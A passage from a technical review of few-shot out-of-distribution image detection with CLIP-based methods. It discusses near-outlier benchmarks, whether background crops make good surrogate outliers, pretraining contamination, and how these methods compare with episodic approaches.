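If that share holds for the whole test set, a detector that correctly accepts known classes can't score much above 0.82 on SUN, because it should rank 36% of the supposed outliers no lower than ordinary known images. Yet IIM's reported score is 0.966. Bai and colleagues may have counted too many images as containing known classes, for instance by including scenes where the known object is minor. Detectors may also partly separate the datasets by composition, since ImageNet photographs usually centre on one object and SUN photographs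 show whole scenes. In that case, the high scores would overstate how well detectors recognise unknown classes.

### Near outliers

Zeng and colleagues also tested two small groups of ImageNet classes chosen for their similarity, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. Each served in turn as the known classes, with the other as the outliers. The few-shot methods used 16 images per class:

| Method | ImageNet-10 known, AUROC | FPR95 | ImageNet-20 known, AUROC | FPR95 |
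|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, zero-shot | 0.987 | 0.050 | 0.977 | 0.125 |
| GL-MCM, zero-shot | 0.980 | 0.101 | 0.986 | 0.090 |
| LoCoOp | 0.975 | 0.112 | 0.978 | 0.120 |
| Local-Prompt | 0.991 | 0.039 | 0.988 | 0.062 |

LoCoOp's average AUROC is below that of both zero-shot scores, although it beats them on far outliers. Learning to ignore sky and grass doesn't help much in telling a known animal from an unknown one in the same field. Local-Prompt does better than CLIP alone, but the test doesn't show whether its outliers or its region prompts are responsible.

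Every score here is above those in the main benchmark, even though near outliers should be harder to detect than far ones. This is probably because the class lists are shorter. An unknown photograph is less likely to resemble one of 10 or 20 known classes than one of 1,000. These results therefore don't show how well near-OOD detection works with a long class list.

### Does background look like the unknown?

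Every method that cuts up known images relies on the leftover parts resembling what the detector will later have to reject. This is plausible for some test sets. Bai and colleagues point out that crops often contain textures, plants and animals, and their one-shot method raised AUROC from MCM's 0.861 to 0.944 on Texture and from 0.946 to 0.974 on iNaturalist. The gain on Places was only 0.014, and on SUN the method scored below MCM.

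They also compared crops of the known photographs with real outliers, using 100 ImageNet classes as the known data. With one image per class, crops gave an average AUROC of 0.951, photographs of birds 0.861, and random noise 0.857. Training on iNaturalist outliers gave 0.996 on iNaturalist itself but 0.696 on Texture, a clear case of overfitting to one source. A varied collection of texture images worked much better, averaging 0.944 on the three test sets other than Texture, against 0.948 for crops. This suggests that the outliers needn't be backgrounds of the particular classes.

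Crops can't show whole objects that aren't in the photograph. A photograph of a lion, for example, contains no tiger, and the part that most resembles one is probably the lion's own fur. To get harder outliers, a method has to crop closer to the object, where false outliers are more likely.

IIM has the greatest risk of labelling regions that show the class as outliers. In the lion photograph, 80 regions show the animal. If $k$ were 20 and all the lion regions ranked first, the next 20 regions, which IIM labels as outliers, would also show the lion. Chen and colleagues criticise Local-Prompt because its least similar crop may still resemble the class, but taking the second-best regions doesn't avoid this problem. Rotating a bottle, the earlier example of negative augmentation, failed for the same reason.

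IIM nevertheless has the best results in the table. Perhaps the second-best regions are usually ambiguous edges, or the false outliers do little harm because the top regions pull the class prompt back. IIM's new score may also account for much of its performance. Comparing IIM with a version trained on outliers from random regions, using the same score for both, would help separate these explanations.

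### What CLIP already knows

A vision-language model may have seen the test outliers during pretraining, which is the objection Rafiee and colleagues raised to detectors pretrained on ImageNet-21K. *LoCoOp* avoids this objection by defining known classes as those on the current task's list, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. A photograph of a familiar flower is therefore still OOD if the flower isn't on the list. This definition suits many applications, but it means the benchmark doesn't test how a model handles kinds of things it has never seen.

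NegLabel, a zero-shot method, provides strong evidence that CLIP can already match images from many of the unknown classes to suitable words. It compares each photograph with the known class names and with a large collection of other words. Zeng and colleagues report that on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, it reaches an AUROC of 0.995 and accepts only 1.9% of the outliers at the 95% setting, compared with 15.2% for GL-MCM. Its average AUROC over the four sets is 0.942, higher than that of most methods in the table that use labelled images.

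This evidence concerns concepts, and checking whether CLIP also trained on the test photographs themselves would require searching its pretraining data for copies. Even without such copies, a detector built on CLIP has an advantage over one trained on only 64 base classes. That advantage should shrink for images that are rare on the web, such as scans from an unusual instrument.

### A different task from episodic detection

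*LoCoOp* mentions OOD-MAML's small test datasets as a sign of what few-shot methods can achieve without CLIP. But OOD-MAML had to learn new classes in every task and reject other classes from the same dataset, whereas LoCoOp uses one fixed list of classes and is tested on outliers from other datasets. Because the tasks differ, OOD-MAML's AUROC of about 0.67 and LoCoOp's 0.935 don't show which method would do better on either task.

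Unlike episodic methods, CLIP methods also receive the names of the classes, which can resolve ambiguity in the examples. Five photographs of pugs might mean "pugs" or "dogs", and the name "dog" makes it clear that a Newfoundland should be accepted too. But when a class has no useful name, such as a user's own dog or a machine part known only by a serial number, the user has to rely on the photographs. GP-Adapter could use them directly, though its default settings give the image side a weight of only 0.15.

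The methods also differ in how long they take to switch tasks. A prototypical network learns five new classes by computing five averages, while LoCoOp trains its prompts for 50 epochs. GP-Adapter needs no gradient steps, so it seems the best suited of the CLIP methods to tasks that change often.

The near-OOD results with 10 and 20 classes suggest that CLIP would probably do very well on the running example if it were given the words "lion", "vase", "school bus", "crab" and "guitar". But MiniImageNet consists of ordinary photographs of things with common names, so its novel classes would hardly be novel to CLIP, and a high score would mostly reflect pretraining.

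A fairer comparison would give both kinds of method the same encoder and the same five-way tasks, with outliers drawn from the remaining classes. It would also run each task with and without class names. Boudiaf and colleagues' tests of OSLO with ten pretrained encoders come closest to this, since they keep the episodic task and change only the features. Their fungus and aircraft tasks would be a good start, because the classes differ in fine details that a general description of the photograph would omit.
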